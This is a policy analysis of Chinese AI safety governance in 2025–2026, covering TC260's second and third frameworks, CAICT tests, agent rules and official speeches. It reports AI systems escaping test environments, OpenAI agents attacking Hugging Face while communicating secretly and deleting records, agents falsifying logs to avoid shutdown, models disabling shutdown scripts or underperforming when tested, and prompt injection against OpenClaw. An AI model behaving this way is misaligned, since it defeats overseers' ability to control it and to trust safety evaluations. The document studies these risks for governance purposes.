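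Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. An increase is consistent with the rapid growth in model capabilities that year, but its size is less certain because it coincided with the new version of the platform, and a change in the tests could account for part of it.

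### What each route won

The advocates who appealed to science and international standing gained CnAISDA, an organisation that could speak for China abroad, along with a published set of thresholds and regular test results. The security articles of December 2024 to March 2025 produced nothing comparable. CnAISDA did, however, lack the domestic role that Lu Chuanying had wanted for a coordinating body. The advocates who appealed to science and standing also gave more attention to loss of control than the CICIR and CASTED articles did.

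Domestic officials had more reason to listen to the security writers, because these writers argued in terms that the responsible offices already used. The emergency plan of February 2025 gave officials the task of monitoring AI safety, though the security writers' articles probably did not prompt it. CnAISDA's founders, by contrast, offered the government a place in foreign discussions, which it could accept without asking anything of Chinese companies.

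The two groups were connected. Fu heads the Tsinghua centre where Lu was an outside expert, and both groups could take encouragement from the Third Plenum decision. Preparations for CnAISDA began before the CICIR essay appeared, so CnAISDA's founders cannot have turned to diplomacy because the security argument had failed.

Neither CnAISDA nor Concordia can stop a company from releasing a model that has crossed a red line. The CAC could do so through its filing process, but it would first have to add red lines to its requirements.

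## September 2025 to spring 2026: the second governance framework

TC260 published the second edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 15 September 2025. The security articles of the previous winter had been out for more than five months and CnAISDA had existed for seven, so this was the first edition that either group of advocates could have influenced. It made preventing loss of control a governing principle, whereas the first edition had given that risk one sentence in a list. The standards, laws and tests of the next six months gave loss of control much less emphasis.

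### The two editions compared

The second edition has the same main parts as the first: principles, risks, technical measures and guidelines. The largest changes are a finer classification of risks and a system for grading them, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, an article by SESEC, a European project that posts a standards expert to China. The first edition covered inherent and application risks, and TC260 added derivative risks, which are wider effects on society and the environment, such as job losses and pressure on energy supplies.

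| Subject | First edition (2024) | Second edition (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | AI reduces the skill a non-expert needs | Training data and document retrieval can supply the knowledge |
| Weapons data in training | Exclude it, as a remedy for harmful content and data leaks | Exclude it, as a remedy for weapons misuse |
| AI seizing control | It acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power | The same, after a sudden leap in intelligence |
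| Class of that risk | Ethical risk of application | Derivative risk |
| Human control | Advice to users in key sectors | A governing principle, and the first item in an appendix on trustworthy AI |
| Emergency stop | Emergency controls in key sectors | Circuit breakers and one-click control for extreme situations |
| Grading | The concept only | Five levels, based on three factors |

TC260 now explains that the broad data used to train AI models may include the basics of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Some systems also look up outside documents while answering, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Terrorists could use such systems to design and produce weapons, as Jiang reported in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (2025), an article in the state newspaper *China Daily*.

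TC260 calls this danger "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of such weapons. The phrase refers to governments losing control of knowledge, which can happen even when the AI system is working exactly as its operator intends. Counting mentions of loss of control in the second edition therefore overstates how much of it concerns AI escaping human control.

Sheehan and Singer think the passage may be the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern AI training inevitably takes in dual-use knowledge. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* repeats their reading. "Inevitably" is a little strong, since in Jiang's account the data only "may" include such knowledge. But the passage attributes part of the danger to the model itself, whereas the first edition concentrated on the person who misuses it.

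The advice to keep sensitive weapons data out of training dates from 2024. A model trained without that data can still retrieve it from an outside document, a route TC260 itself describes.

### The principle on loss of control

The second edition added the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control." According to Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, it guards against runaway risks that could threaten human survival and development. Hong and Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Lab, both described the principle as an addition in commentaries on the framework, and The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* also describes it as new. TC260 kept the principle in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026).

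Hong also wrote that the second edition brought existential risks, such as AI-designed weapons and uncontrollable AI, into policy considerations. This exaggerates the change, because the first edition already had an entry on each. TC260 raised the concern to the level of a principle, which is meant to guide the whole framework, whereas an entry in the list applies to one risk.

TC260 also extended its account of how an AI might seize control, adding that a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence could come first. This resembles the "intelligence explosion" in the 2021 article by Gao Wen and his co-authors, although TC260 names no cause for the leap.

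The appendix on trustworthy AI begins with human control. TC260 calls for a control system at critical stages, so that people make the final decision. For extreme situations, it suggests circuit breakers, which halt a system when something goes wrong, and one-click control. China's ambassador to the United Nations had already asked for a "pause button" in 2023, before anyone argued for an emergency stop on national security grounds.

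As in the first edition, an emergency stop would not halt a model that had already copied itself elsewhere. TC260 still lists the takeover scenario separately from the dangers inherent in the technology. Jiang describes it as a derivative risk, along with emotional dependence on chatbots and changing views of childbirth.

The revised guidelines partly make up for this. TC260 organised its first set by audience, with separate advice for developers, providers and users. The second set follows an AI system from research through deployment to use, and gives developers more to do before release than they had in 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* counts more than 30 measures, including a way for developers to return to an earlier version of a model.

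### Open models and grading

Sheehan and Singer call the second edition the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. TC260 warns that defects in a base model can spread to every product built on it, and that open-weight models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models".

The countermeasure is to assess more thoroughly how security flaws spread from one model to the next. Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying. It addresses only the first danger, because a criminal can still retrain a model with no inherited flaws to write malicious software.

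Some Chinese researchers were already working on the second danger. A team at South China University of Technology trained models to give harmless, irrelevant answers to dangerous requests, such as instructions for making coffee when someone asks how to make a bomb. If an attacker then tries to retrain the model for harmful use, the model loses much of its general ability to follow instructions. According to *AI Safety in China #23*, the method did better than alternatives on several benchmarks.

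The urgency of the problem is disputed. CAICT reported that KawaiiGPT, a chatbot for hackers, had spread on the code-sharing site GitHub in September 2025 and took under five minutes to install. But ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, which translates part of CAICT's report, cites an outside analysis that found such tools technically underwhelming.

Two legal scholars at Tongji University, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, argued that open models did not yet need urgent regulation but that a jump in capabilities could quickly change this. They thought China lacked adequate means to assess open models or track their spread, and proposed a permanent risk assessment centre that would sort models by how capable they are and how widely they circulate.

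The new grading system runs from low to extremely serious risk. Officials are to consider how intelligent an AI system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. TC260 wants the regulators of individual sectors, such as health or finance, to adapt the grading system to their own fields.

Intelligence now counts towards a system's grade, which matters for frontier risk because a very capable model can be dangerous even if few people use it. The other two factors concern use. If a laboratory built a model that could design a pathogen and gave only a dozen researchers access, the model would score high on intelligence and low on scale, and its grade would depend on how a regulator weighed the two. The thresholds that Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI had published in July avoid this problem, because crossing a red line for one dangerous ability can be enough to restrict a model.

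Sheehan and Singer consider the grading system high-level and a bit bureaucratic. Within ten days of publishing the framework, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard to make the system more specific. In April 2026, grading was still on TC260's list of priorities for the year.

### Who wrote it

The CAC announced that CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, had organised the drafting under the CAC's guidance. CNCERT brought in specialist AI institutions, research institutes and companies. CNCERT's job is to respond to incidents, which may help to explain why the framework includes circuit breakers.

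The most direct test of the advocates' influence is whether they contributed to the framework. Sheehan and Singer describe its acknowledgements as a list of China's most influential technical organisations close to government, together with leading laboratories, universities and companies. They name two contributors, Alibaba and Huawei. Neither is known to have argued publicly that AI catastrophe is a national security matter. Lu Chuanying's talk at Alibaba in April 2025 is only a weak link between the advocates and the framework.

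Sheehan and Singer's description neither confirms nor rules out a role for CICIR, CASTED or Tongji University, where the security writers worked. It fits the scientists' institutions better, though this is still an inference from the phrase "leading research labs", which naturally describes Shanghai AI Lab, a contributor to TC260's technical document of February 2024.

Sheehan and Singer read the drafting as an example of how the party-state tries to understand a new technology before deciding what to do. The experts produce a technical reference that officials can later turn into standards. This gives the experts a real part in describing risks, but the regulator still decides which risks create legal duties.

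The second edition's content shows little sign of the security writers' influence. The weapons entry and the takeover scenario both date from 2024. The ideas most particular to the security articles, such as CASTED's register of dual-use laboratories and Lu's proposed institution for coordinating AI safety, do not appear in the summaries of the second edition by Sheehan and Singer, SESEC and Geopolitechs. The new principle fits Lu's argument that governments should plan for existential risk, but it fits equally well with the scientists' warnings and the call for human control in Xi's initiative of October 2023.

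Wang wrote in his commentary, which the CAC published on its website, that the framework guards the bottom line of national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. The security writers had wanted officials to see extinction and national security together in this way. But Wang's laboratory was a founding member of CnAISDA, whose leaders had relied on science and international standing, and he was explaining a text that was already final. His commentary is therefore better evidence that security language had spread to the scientists' institutions than that this language had changed the framework.

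The drafters gave a technical reason for the revision. In the preface they say that AI had advanced "beyond expectation", citing models that reason better and small open models that are cheap to run. DeepSeek's R1, released early in 2025, was both a reasoning model and an open one. These two developments would explain the new material on open models and probably some of the concern about sudden leaps.

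Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, doubts that academics have much influence in general. It says scholars still debate AI governance intensely, but the government has become much more cautious and many of these debates seem to have little effect on policy. It argues that the CAC uses the annual framework to stay influential while it is in no hurry to issue new binding rules. On this account, the framework would have grown each year whatever the advocates wrote.

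This scepticism is compatible with Sheehan and Singer's account if one separates binding from non-binding texts. Experts helped write a non-binding framework, but the binding rules that many scholars wanted did not appear. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told CCTV News in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can still measure companies against the framework even though it is not mandatory. He named employment, ethics and the principles of trustworthy AI as additions in the second edition but, unlike Wang and Hong, did not single out loss of control.

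### Emergencies, law and arms control

On 22 September 2025, a week after the framework, TC260 issued guidelines for responding to AI emergencies. They follow up on Xi's April call for emergency response and are more practical than anything in the framework. Under the guidelines, AI service providers should form response teams, hold drills, monitor their models' inputs and outputs, and report significant incidents to regulators. After an incident, they should investigate and revise their plans.

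The guidelines cover incidents involving harmful content, data security and cyberattacks. Providers grade each incident on four levels according to the importance of the affected service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. *AI Safety in China #23* gives large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security as its example of the most serious level. TC260 did use the language of national security here, but applied it to misinformation, the danger that Chinese regulators already policed most closely.

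Concordia found brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks but none to loss of control or other dangerous misuse. A chatbot that shares hacking techniques counts as a content incident. A model that copied itself out of its developer's servers would not fit neatly under any of the three types unless someone treated it as a cyberattack. Concordia expects the teams and reporting channels to be useful for such cases later. This is plausible, since a company needs someone to call in any emergency, but a drill for leaked data does not teach staff how to recognise a model that is deceiving them.

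On 28 October, the legislature revised the Cybersecurity Law for the first time since it took effect in 2017, adding an article on AI. Under the article, the state will support research, supply data and computing power, improve ethical guidelines, and strengthen risk monitoring, evaluation and oversight. The article also promotes the use of AI in cybersecurity.

Advocates gained only a statement of intent from this revision, though they might have gained much more, since a law ranks far above a TC260 framework. The article is in the chapter on support and promotion, which sets out what the state will do, and Concordia concludes that it places no new duty on developers. The article also does not mention the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, the frontier risk closest to the law's subject.

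Legal scholars continued to ask for more. Zhou Hui, who leads the work on one of the model AI laws, proposed giving the State Council the power to suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that he cited leading AI scientists on the danger to human survival and rejected the approach of "develop first, regulate later", which the CICIR essay had also called untenable. The power he proposed would bind companies in a way that no security writer's proposal did. He conceded that Chinese lawyers disagreed on whether the country needed a comprehensive AI law.

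On 27 November the State Council Information Office published a white paper on arms control that describes the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals as "increasingly prominent". Concordia believes the white paper is the first policy document directly from the central government to highlight that combination. It also calls for human control of weapon systems and for "safe, reliable and controllable" military applications of AI.

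The white paper is narrower than the framework. Its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues do not mention dangers from AI, although CASTED's researchers had specifically argued that AI's biological risks were a security issue. Concordia suggests that the white paper mentions AI's chemical risks because China had recently co-hosted a workshop on AI and chemical safety with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and wanted credit for it.

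Experts in the security establishment were meanwhile paying more attention to loss of control. The CICIR essay of December 2024 had concentrated on misuse. In an interview in the autumn of 2025, CICIR's Li Yan named two global risks, loss of control over self-learning AI and great powers misjudging each other, though most of the interview criticised American strategy. Scientists and TC260 had both raised loss of control well before CICIR's published work did, so the security scholars seem to have followed others on this danger rather than led.

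The same is true of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. In November an expert group led by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and Zeng Yi published a report there that warned of "uncontrollable risks that could threaten human survival and development". Hong had used almost the same words to explain TC260's principle. Zeng, an advocate from the scientific group, was now writing for the regulator's forum. The official accounts of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI.

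### CAICT's ranking and its tests

The clearest evidence against a general rise in official concern is a 58-page report on AI safety that CAICT published on 24 November 2025. In it, CAICT ranks risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Loss of control over artificial general intelligence is a medium-to-low priority, since CAICT considers the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term, and the technology immature. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries are a medium priority because they are common, though less harmful.

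This order is reasonable. Regulators have limited staff, and they know how to stop a data leak, whereas reliable tests for loss of control hardly exist. CAICT also recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation. But preparing for rare disasters requires the opposite reasoning, that very severe harm justifies effort even when it is unlikely. The Politburo had grouped AI safety with disaster prevention and industrial accidents in February 2025. Later events have also made it harder to call loss of control unlikely. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, bypassed the test environment of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times.

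The report does not discuss CBRN weapons, which surprised Concordia because CAICT's president had stressed them in public. CAICT observes that foreign tests tend to focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus on whether models comply with Chinese laws, policies and values. This observation from a state institution supports Alex Colville's view of what *anquan* means in practice.

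Cyberattacks received much more attention. CAICT tested 15 open coding models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated two of them high risk, nine medium, three low and one controllable. Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes. When testers used advanced methods to get round the safeguards, the models refused less than 40% of the time. These results measure an early form of catastrophic misuse, one that companies face every day.

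CAICT then appeared to change course. On 10 February 2026 it released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Benchmark, a set of tests it started in 2024. The new version has a frontier-safety dimension covering self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. The benchmark also covers AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) and sectors such as energy and finance.

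The dimension is not entirely new. ChinAI notes that the original benchmark of April 2024 already tested for "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". CAICT's published results in 2025 covered only hallucinations and coding models, so version 2.0 partly revives an earlier interest. The idea cannot have come from the security articles, because the 2024 tests came before them.

It was also uncertain when CAICT would use the new tests. Its first results of 2026 were for agents that run on phones and other devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content but often failed to refuse unsafe tasks. According to ChinAI, CAICT planned to assess coding models, smartphones, agents and development platforms in June and July. *AI Safety in China #26* points out that the plans for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark, and that CAICT had set no clear date for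 testing the frontier risks.

### OpenClaw and a new working group

In early 2026 Chinese agencies responded faster to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that spread rapidly in China, than they had to any essay. On 5 February the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database of security risks in some versions. In mid-March CNCERT warned that hidden instructions on web pages could trick the agent into leaking data. In a manual for safe use published a week later, the Ministry of State Security warned that OpenClaw could spread misinformation. TC260 drafted a guide that covers everything from installing the agent to removing it.

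All this happened in about two months, and Concordia expects it to speed up formal standards for agents. It fits the explanation that new rules follow visible problems, because the agencies were responding to leaks, faulty plug-ins and misread commands. None of their warnings depended on a belief that AI could cause a catastrophe.

On 20 March 2026 TC260 set up a working group devoted to AI safety. A group on emerging technologies had previously handled AI safety alongside subjects such as quantum computing. The working group's chair is Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, who in 2024 had called for an urgent shift of research towards safety. Its four vice-chairs come from CNCERT, CAICT, CNITSEC (the state testing centre) and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

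This is the strongest link between the advocates and the people who write Chinese AI standards. Two of the five leaders come from founding members of CnAISDA, and none comes from CICIR, CASTED or Tongji. The appointment came too late to affect the second framework, but it gave an advocate of frontier safety formal responsibility for later standards. At the first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou asked the group to anticipate frontier risks and to explore ways for countries to recognise each other's test results.

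TC260's priorities for 2026, published four days later, were more conventional. They include risk grading, a measure of companies' safety capabilities, chatbots that imitate people, agent safety, safety guardrails and data protection. Loss of control and weapons misuse are not listed by name, although standards for agents and guardrails could cover both.

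## 2026: state security officials and the third governance framework

In April 2026, TC260's list of priorities for the year did not mention loss of control by name. By mid-September, Xi Jinping, a senior CAC official and the foreign ministry's spokesman had publicly warned of it. TC260 had also published a third edition of its governance framework, which describes AI models deceiving testers and breaking out of test environments. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote about AI the same month but worried mainly about what China's enemies could do with it.

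### Two American events

In the spring of 2026 the American company Anthropic withheld a new model, Mythos, from public release to keep hackers from exploiting it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*. In a May interview published by ChinaTalk, *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, the interviewee said that AI safety had risen much higher on the Chinese government's agenda even before Mythos, but that officials had not made up their minds about it. The interviewee attributed the rise largely to the technology itself, and partly to groups inside China that had some success raising the issue with the leadership.

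In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share models. About 700 agents took part, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington*. They communicated secretly and deleted records of their actions, and OpenAI learned of the breakout from Hugging Face. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, to analyse the attack because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. The incident gave Chinese officials a reason to worry about agents and an argument for China's policy of open models.

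Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing was watching such incidents very closely. A review of September's AI news by Xinhua, the state news agency, covers several more. Anthropic found another case in which one of its models had entered an outsider's computer system without permission during a test. Australia learned only in September that an OpenAI agent had entered a data portal of its public health insurance scheme in June. All the cases in the review involve American AI systems. The Chinese model Kimi K3 bypassed a British test environment in August, before the period the review covers.

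Chen wrote about the danger of people misusing AI, which is the main danger Mythos poses. The CAC paid more attention to the danger of AI acting without orders, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

### Rules for agents

Chinese regulators were working on agents before the Hugging Face attack. In the spring TC260 published a 90-page report identifying 11 threats in how agents perceive, plan, remember and act. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes most of them as near-term problems, such as data leaks, unauthorised tool use and failures that spread from one system to another. Concordia sees some concern about human control in two of the proposed measures, which would limit an agent's autonomy and let people intervene. TC260 also proposed eight new standards and wanted six of them within one to two years.

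In May the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Reuters reported that developers must get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. They must also guard against poisoned data and manipulated algorithms. Users should know what an agent has decided on its own, and they keep the final say.

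Operational loss of control is much broader and milder than the takeover scenario in TC260's frameworks. An agent that deletes a customer's files while tidying a computer is arguably out of control in this sense, even though its owner can still switch it off. But the four abilities in the policy would also help with a more dangerous agent, if it did not hide what it was doing.

Chinese researchers had already found agents that hid what they were doing. A team from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile tested ten leading models in situations where an agent could complete its task only by doing something malicious. Eight misbehaved more than 65% of the time. Agents that expected a shutdown falsified logs and concealed errors to keep running. A second team, at Fudan University, found that weaker agents did harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised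 their actions as legitimate. Concordia AI summarised both papers in the spring, so Chinese engineers could have learned of the problem before the July attack.

In mid-September 2026, China was also still drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, Concordia's chief executive, told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world. It is potentially the year's most important text for frontier risk, because companies would have to comply with it, whereas they can ignore a TC260 framework. Such rules can delay products. According to Outlook India, Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months in 2023 while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI.

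The standard's value for frontier safety will depend on what it requires companies to test. If it covers only permissions and data leaks, it will do for agents roughly what existing rules do for chatbots. Tests for deception, resistance to shutdown and escape would be new in Chinese regulation. A broader AI law was further away. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, said only that China was accelerating research into legislation when he spoke at a UN meeting in August.

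### Xi's speech of 17 July

Xi gave the opening keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, his first in the event's nine years. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by an American group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, quotes the passage on risk. Xi said that with AI advancing so fast, people must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and said that AI should always remain under human control.

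Most of this wording came from the Politburo's phrases of April 2025 and the older phrase about human control. But Xi named loss of control as a danger to prevent, which the Politburo's readout had not done.

Xi also told the authorities to watch AI's "intrinsic and derivative" risks, according to The Straits Times. TC260 added derivative risks to its framework in September 2025 and classed an AI seizing control as one of them. Xi's speechwriters probably took both terms from that framework or from people who had worked with it. If so, a technical committee's classification reached the head of the Party in ten months. That would be better evidence of expert influence than anything in the official texts of early 2025.

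The speech cannot have been a response to the discovery that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, because the attack made news the following week (Transformer, *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*). Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*, published on the day of the speech, already noted Xi's concern with loss of control. Mythos came early enough to have influenced Xi, although it is mainly an example of misuse rather than loss of control.

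Risk was one of four themes in Xi's speech. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays for the Asia Society, contains differing views on how much it matters. Paul Triolo calls Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking and reports a leading safety researcher's joke that they "could have been written by me". Kristy Loke thinks openness, meaning sharing Chinese models and know-how with other countries, was central to all four themes.

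Xi also objected to stretching the concept of national security, according to a Bloomberg story relayed by the Ukrainian site InternetUA. The objection is odd because his own national security doctrine covers about twenty fields. He was probably referring to the United States, which justifies its chip export controls on national security grounds. Bloomberg links the remark to a later passage in which Chen accused unnamed countries of the same thing.

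Xi was therefore probably not criticising Chinese scholars who call AI catastrophe a national security matter, but his remark still makes their argument harder to use abroad. A Chinese delegate who asks for cooperation on loss of control because it threatens national security is using the kind of justification that Xi condemns when Americans use it. The passages on loss of control that MIRI quotes present human control as a matter for everyone, as the scientists and diplomats of 2023 had done, and do not mention national security.

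### Wang Lihong's remarks

On 1 September Wang Lihong, a deputy director of the CAC's cybersecurity bureau, spoke at a press conference for the annual Cybersecurity Week. She described five kinds of risk, which appear in 钛媒体's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) ("CAC: AI Currently Faces Five Kinds of Security Risk"):

1. Technical weaknesses that developers cannot remove make AI's output unreliable.
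2. Leaps in models' abilities overturn the traditional approach to security, and "extreme loss of control" is emerging as a risk.
3. New kinds of AI product bring new kinds of risk.
4. People misuse AI in ways that damage social order and ethics.
5. The world faces "technological hegemony" in AI.

According to Reuters, Wang wanted particular vigilance against leading models that bypass test environments, get round safety limits and attack real systems outside. OpenAI's agents had done all of this seven weeks earlier, when they attacked Hugging Face. Her description is much closer to that incident than to any Chinese essay on national security. But she put loss of control second on a list that also includes hegemony, a standard Chinese term for American dominance. Concordia AI headlined its 10 September newsletter with the regulator's attention to loss of control and to the combination of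 AI and biology.

### Chen Yixin's article

On 13 September, Chen published an article in *China Cyberspace*, the CAC's journal, under a title that translates as "Comprehensively Build a Strong AI Security Barrier and Promote the Healthy and Orderly Development of AI". His *Qiushi* essay of April 2025 had given technological change only one paragraph, whereas this whole article was about AI. Caixin reported that he tied it to the new Five-Year Plan's programme for modernising the national security system.

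He begins by noting that AI products had more than 500 million users in China by June 2026. The financial site JRJ quotes most of his list of six risks. The table sorts the risks by who or what causes the harm.

| Risk | Source of the harm | Chen's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | "Hostile forces" that use generative AI | Deepfakes, AI-written posts and automated accounts that spread political rumours |
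| Cyberattacks | States and organisations with strong models | Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model |
| Espionage and leaks | Foreign intelligence agencies; careless Chinese users | AI tools that collect data; sensitive material entered into foreign products; remote takeover of agents such as OpenClaw |
| Unequal development | Countries with a technological lead | Export controls, monopolised standards, closed models |
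| Social governance | Opaque systems and outdated rules | Poisoned data; unclear responsibility for automated decisions |
| Warfare | Armed forces | Intelligence and targeting in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran |

None of the six is an AI system that escapes human control. Chen comes closest when discussing cyberattacks, where he writes of fully automatic attack and defence and of AI fighting AI, but he has in mind countries and organisations that use AI to find flaws in bulk and chain them into an attack on China's critical infrastructure. With OpenClaw, he worries that an outsider could take over the agent. On automated decisions, he argues that nobody knows whom to hold responsible.

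Several newspapers presented the article as a warning about threats to Party rule. The Los Angeles Times wrote that Chen had warned that "runaway AI capabilities" could threaten Communist Party control. The part about the Party is fair, because Chen writes that AI-generated propaganda directly threatens China's political, institutional and ideological security, which in practice includes the Party's hold on power. In the English summary *2026*, the American translator Cowhig (2026) also takes the passage to be about the Party's governing position.

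"Runaway" is misleading because the passage describes people who fully control the AI and use it against the Party. The New York Times was more accurate. According to World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States that relayed its report, Chen seemed more concerned about foreign forces using AI to subvert Party rule than about AI getting out of control. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that Chen's assessment reflected private thinking in Xi's government. That may be true of Chen's fears about propaganda and hacking, but the official's comment isn't evidence that Chen fears a rogue AI.

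His remedies fit the problem as he describes it. Lianhe Zaobao, a Singapore newspaper, lists them as Party leadership, closer coordination between agencies, early warning, a platform for supervising AI safety, regular guidance for companies, and more research on chips and software. These would help against spies and hackers, but as the newspaper reports them, none requires developers to test models for dangerous abilities before release. China Daily used a milder headline for foreign readers, *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

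Chen was more likely than most to be persuaded by the security argument, given his ministry's ties to CICIR. Yet his six risks do not include CBRN misuse, a main concern of the CICIR essay of December 2024. He shares the essay's more ordinary concerns, such as deepfakes, cyberattacks and China's technological lag. AI had become a larger subject for the security ministry, but the minister had adopted little of what distinguished the advocates' argument.

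The article also shows how the national security label can turn attention towards foreigners. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, told the New York Times that Beijing treats foreign models as a direct threat and AI safety as a contest between adversaries. Chinese agencies had acted this way before the article appeared. In July, after Anthropic acknowledged the tracking code in its programming tool, the industry ministry issued a warning about a "backdoor" through its vulnerability database, according to Global Times' *Emerging risks, 'backdoor' incident point to necessity of fairer, inclusive AI*. Anthropic had added the code to stop competitors from copying its models.

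### The third framework

TC260 released the third edition of its framework on 14 September, the day after Chen's article, so the article cannot have shaped it. TC260 writes in the preface that AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and that this brings automated cyberattacks and physical harm. It adds that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own progress, because models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. TC260 wants people to be alert to the possibility that the speed and direction of this progress will exceed human foresight and control.

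This is the intelligence explosion described in Gao Wen's 2021 article. It also explains the sudden leap in intelligence that the second framework described without giving a cause. TC260 now treats self-improvement as already under way, but the preface only calls for attention and sets no limit on using AI to develop AI.

TC260 kept the 2025 principle on preventing loss of control but gave it new content. The principle now singles out agents whose behaviour gets out of control. The rest is taken almost word for word from Xi's July speech, in the same order: laws and regulations, technical monitoring, early warning, emergency response, a firm line of security, the prevention of abuse, and human control at all times.

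The larger change is in the list of risks. Under the inherent risks of models, TC260 has an entry on behaviour that departs from expectations. To complete a task, a model may take permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get round safeguards, deceive testers, hide its abilities or refuse instructions. A box beside the entry gives three kinds of example from industry reports:

- a model that disabled a shutdown script so that it could continue its task
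- models that noticed they were in a test and deliberately did worse or concealed what they had done
- models that broke out of isolation and entered real outside systems in order to score better on a test

TC260 names no company, but the last example closely resembles the Hugging Face attack. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes a model harder to control and interrupt, and makes safety test results harder to trust.

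The first two editions classed the danger of an AI seizing control as an ethical or derivative risk, separate from risks in the model's design. The third still classes escape from human control as a derivative risk, but it now lists the behaviours that could lead to it as inherent risks. Those behaviours therefore fall under TC260's separate countermeasures for inherent risks, which apply to model developers. The third edition also restores deception, which TC260 had dropped from the first.

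Another entry, on cyber risks, covers agents that attack computer systems on their own initiative. An agent with a legitimate goal may break rules, form the intention to attack and carry out the attack, and in serious cases cause a widespread incident without warning. This places loss of control within cybersecurity, where TC260 and the CAC have the most authority and experience.

#### Agents, ideology and export controls

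The appendix on agents is by far the longest of the three. The South Korean news site OhmyNews observes that its method comes from staff management. Each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person must approve high-risk operations. When a company retires an agent, it withdraws the agent's credentials and ends any processes still running.

These controls would limit the damage from an agent that makes mistakes, and clearing leftover processes would help with one that tries to keep running. They are weaker against an agent that steals someone else's credentials, which TC260 lists as a separate danger.

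The third edition is at least as broad as its predecessors on political matters. According to OhmyNews, it covers cognitive warfare, illegal information that threatens ideological security, and "information cocoons", in which people see only what they already like. The appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to have to choose sides. These points could all appear in a Chinese diplomatic speech, and none would help to keep an AI system under control.

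OhmyNews singles out the entry on export controls as the most notable in the document. The entry appears in the Chinese text among the inherent risks of computing facilities. TC260 writes that certain countries use technological monopolies and export controls to create barriers and maliciously cut supply chains, so China may lose access to chips, software and services. This puts American trade policy in the same class of risk as a model that deceives its testers. The first framework already had an entry on foreign restrictions.

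OhmyNews concludes that Americans fear technology that escapes human control, while China fears technology that escapes the order of state and society. This contrast is too sharp, because the entry on deception shows that TC260 fears both. The English version plays down this mix of concerns for foreign readers. Its table of contents always translates *anquan* as "safety", although the document covers ideology and supply chains as well as accidents.

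#### Who wrote it and how they explained it

新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released") names two of the bodies behind the text, the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's centre for data and technology. Both belong to the CAC's system. OhmyNews puts the total at 26 research institutes, universities and companies. In 2025 the national computer emergency response centre had organised the drafting, so the work had moved closer to the regulator.

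Two advocates of frontier safety had roles in TC260's working group on AI safety. Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab had chaired it since March, and Concordia AI had joined as a member. These roles allowed them to comment on TC260's work, but do not show that either contributed to the framework.

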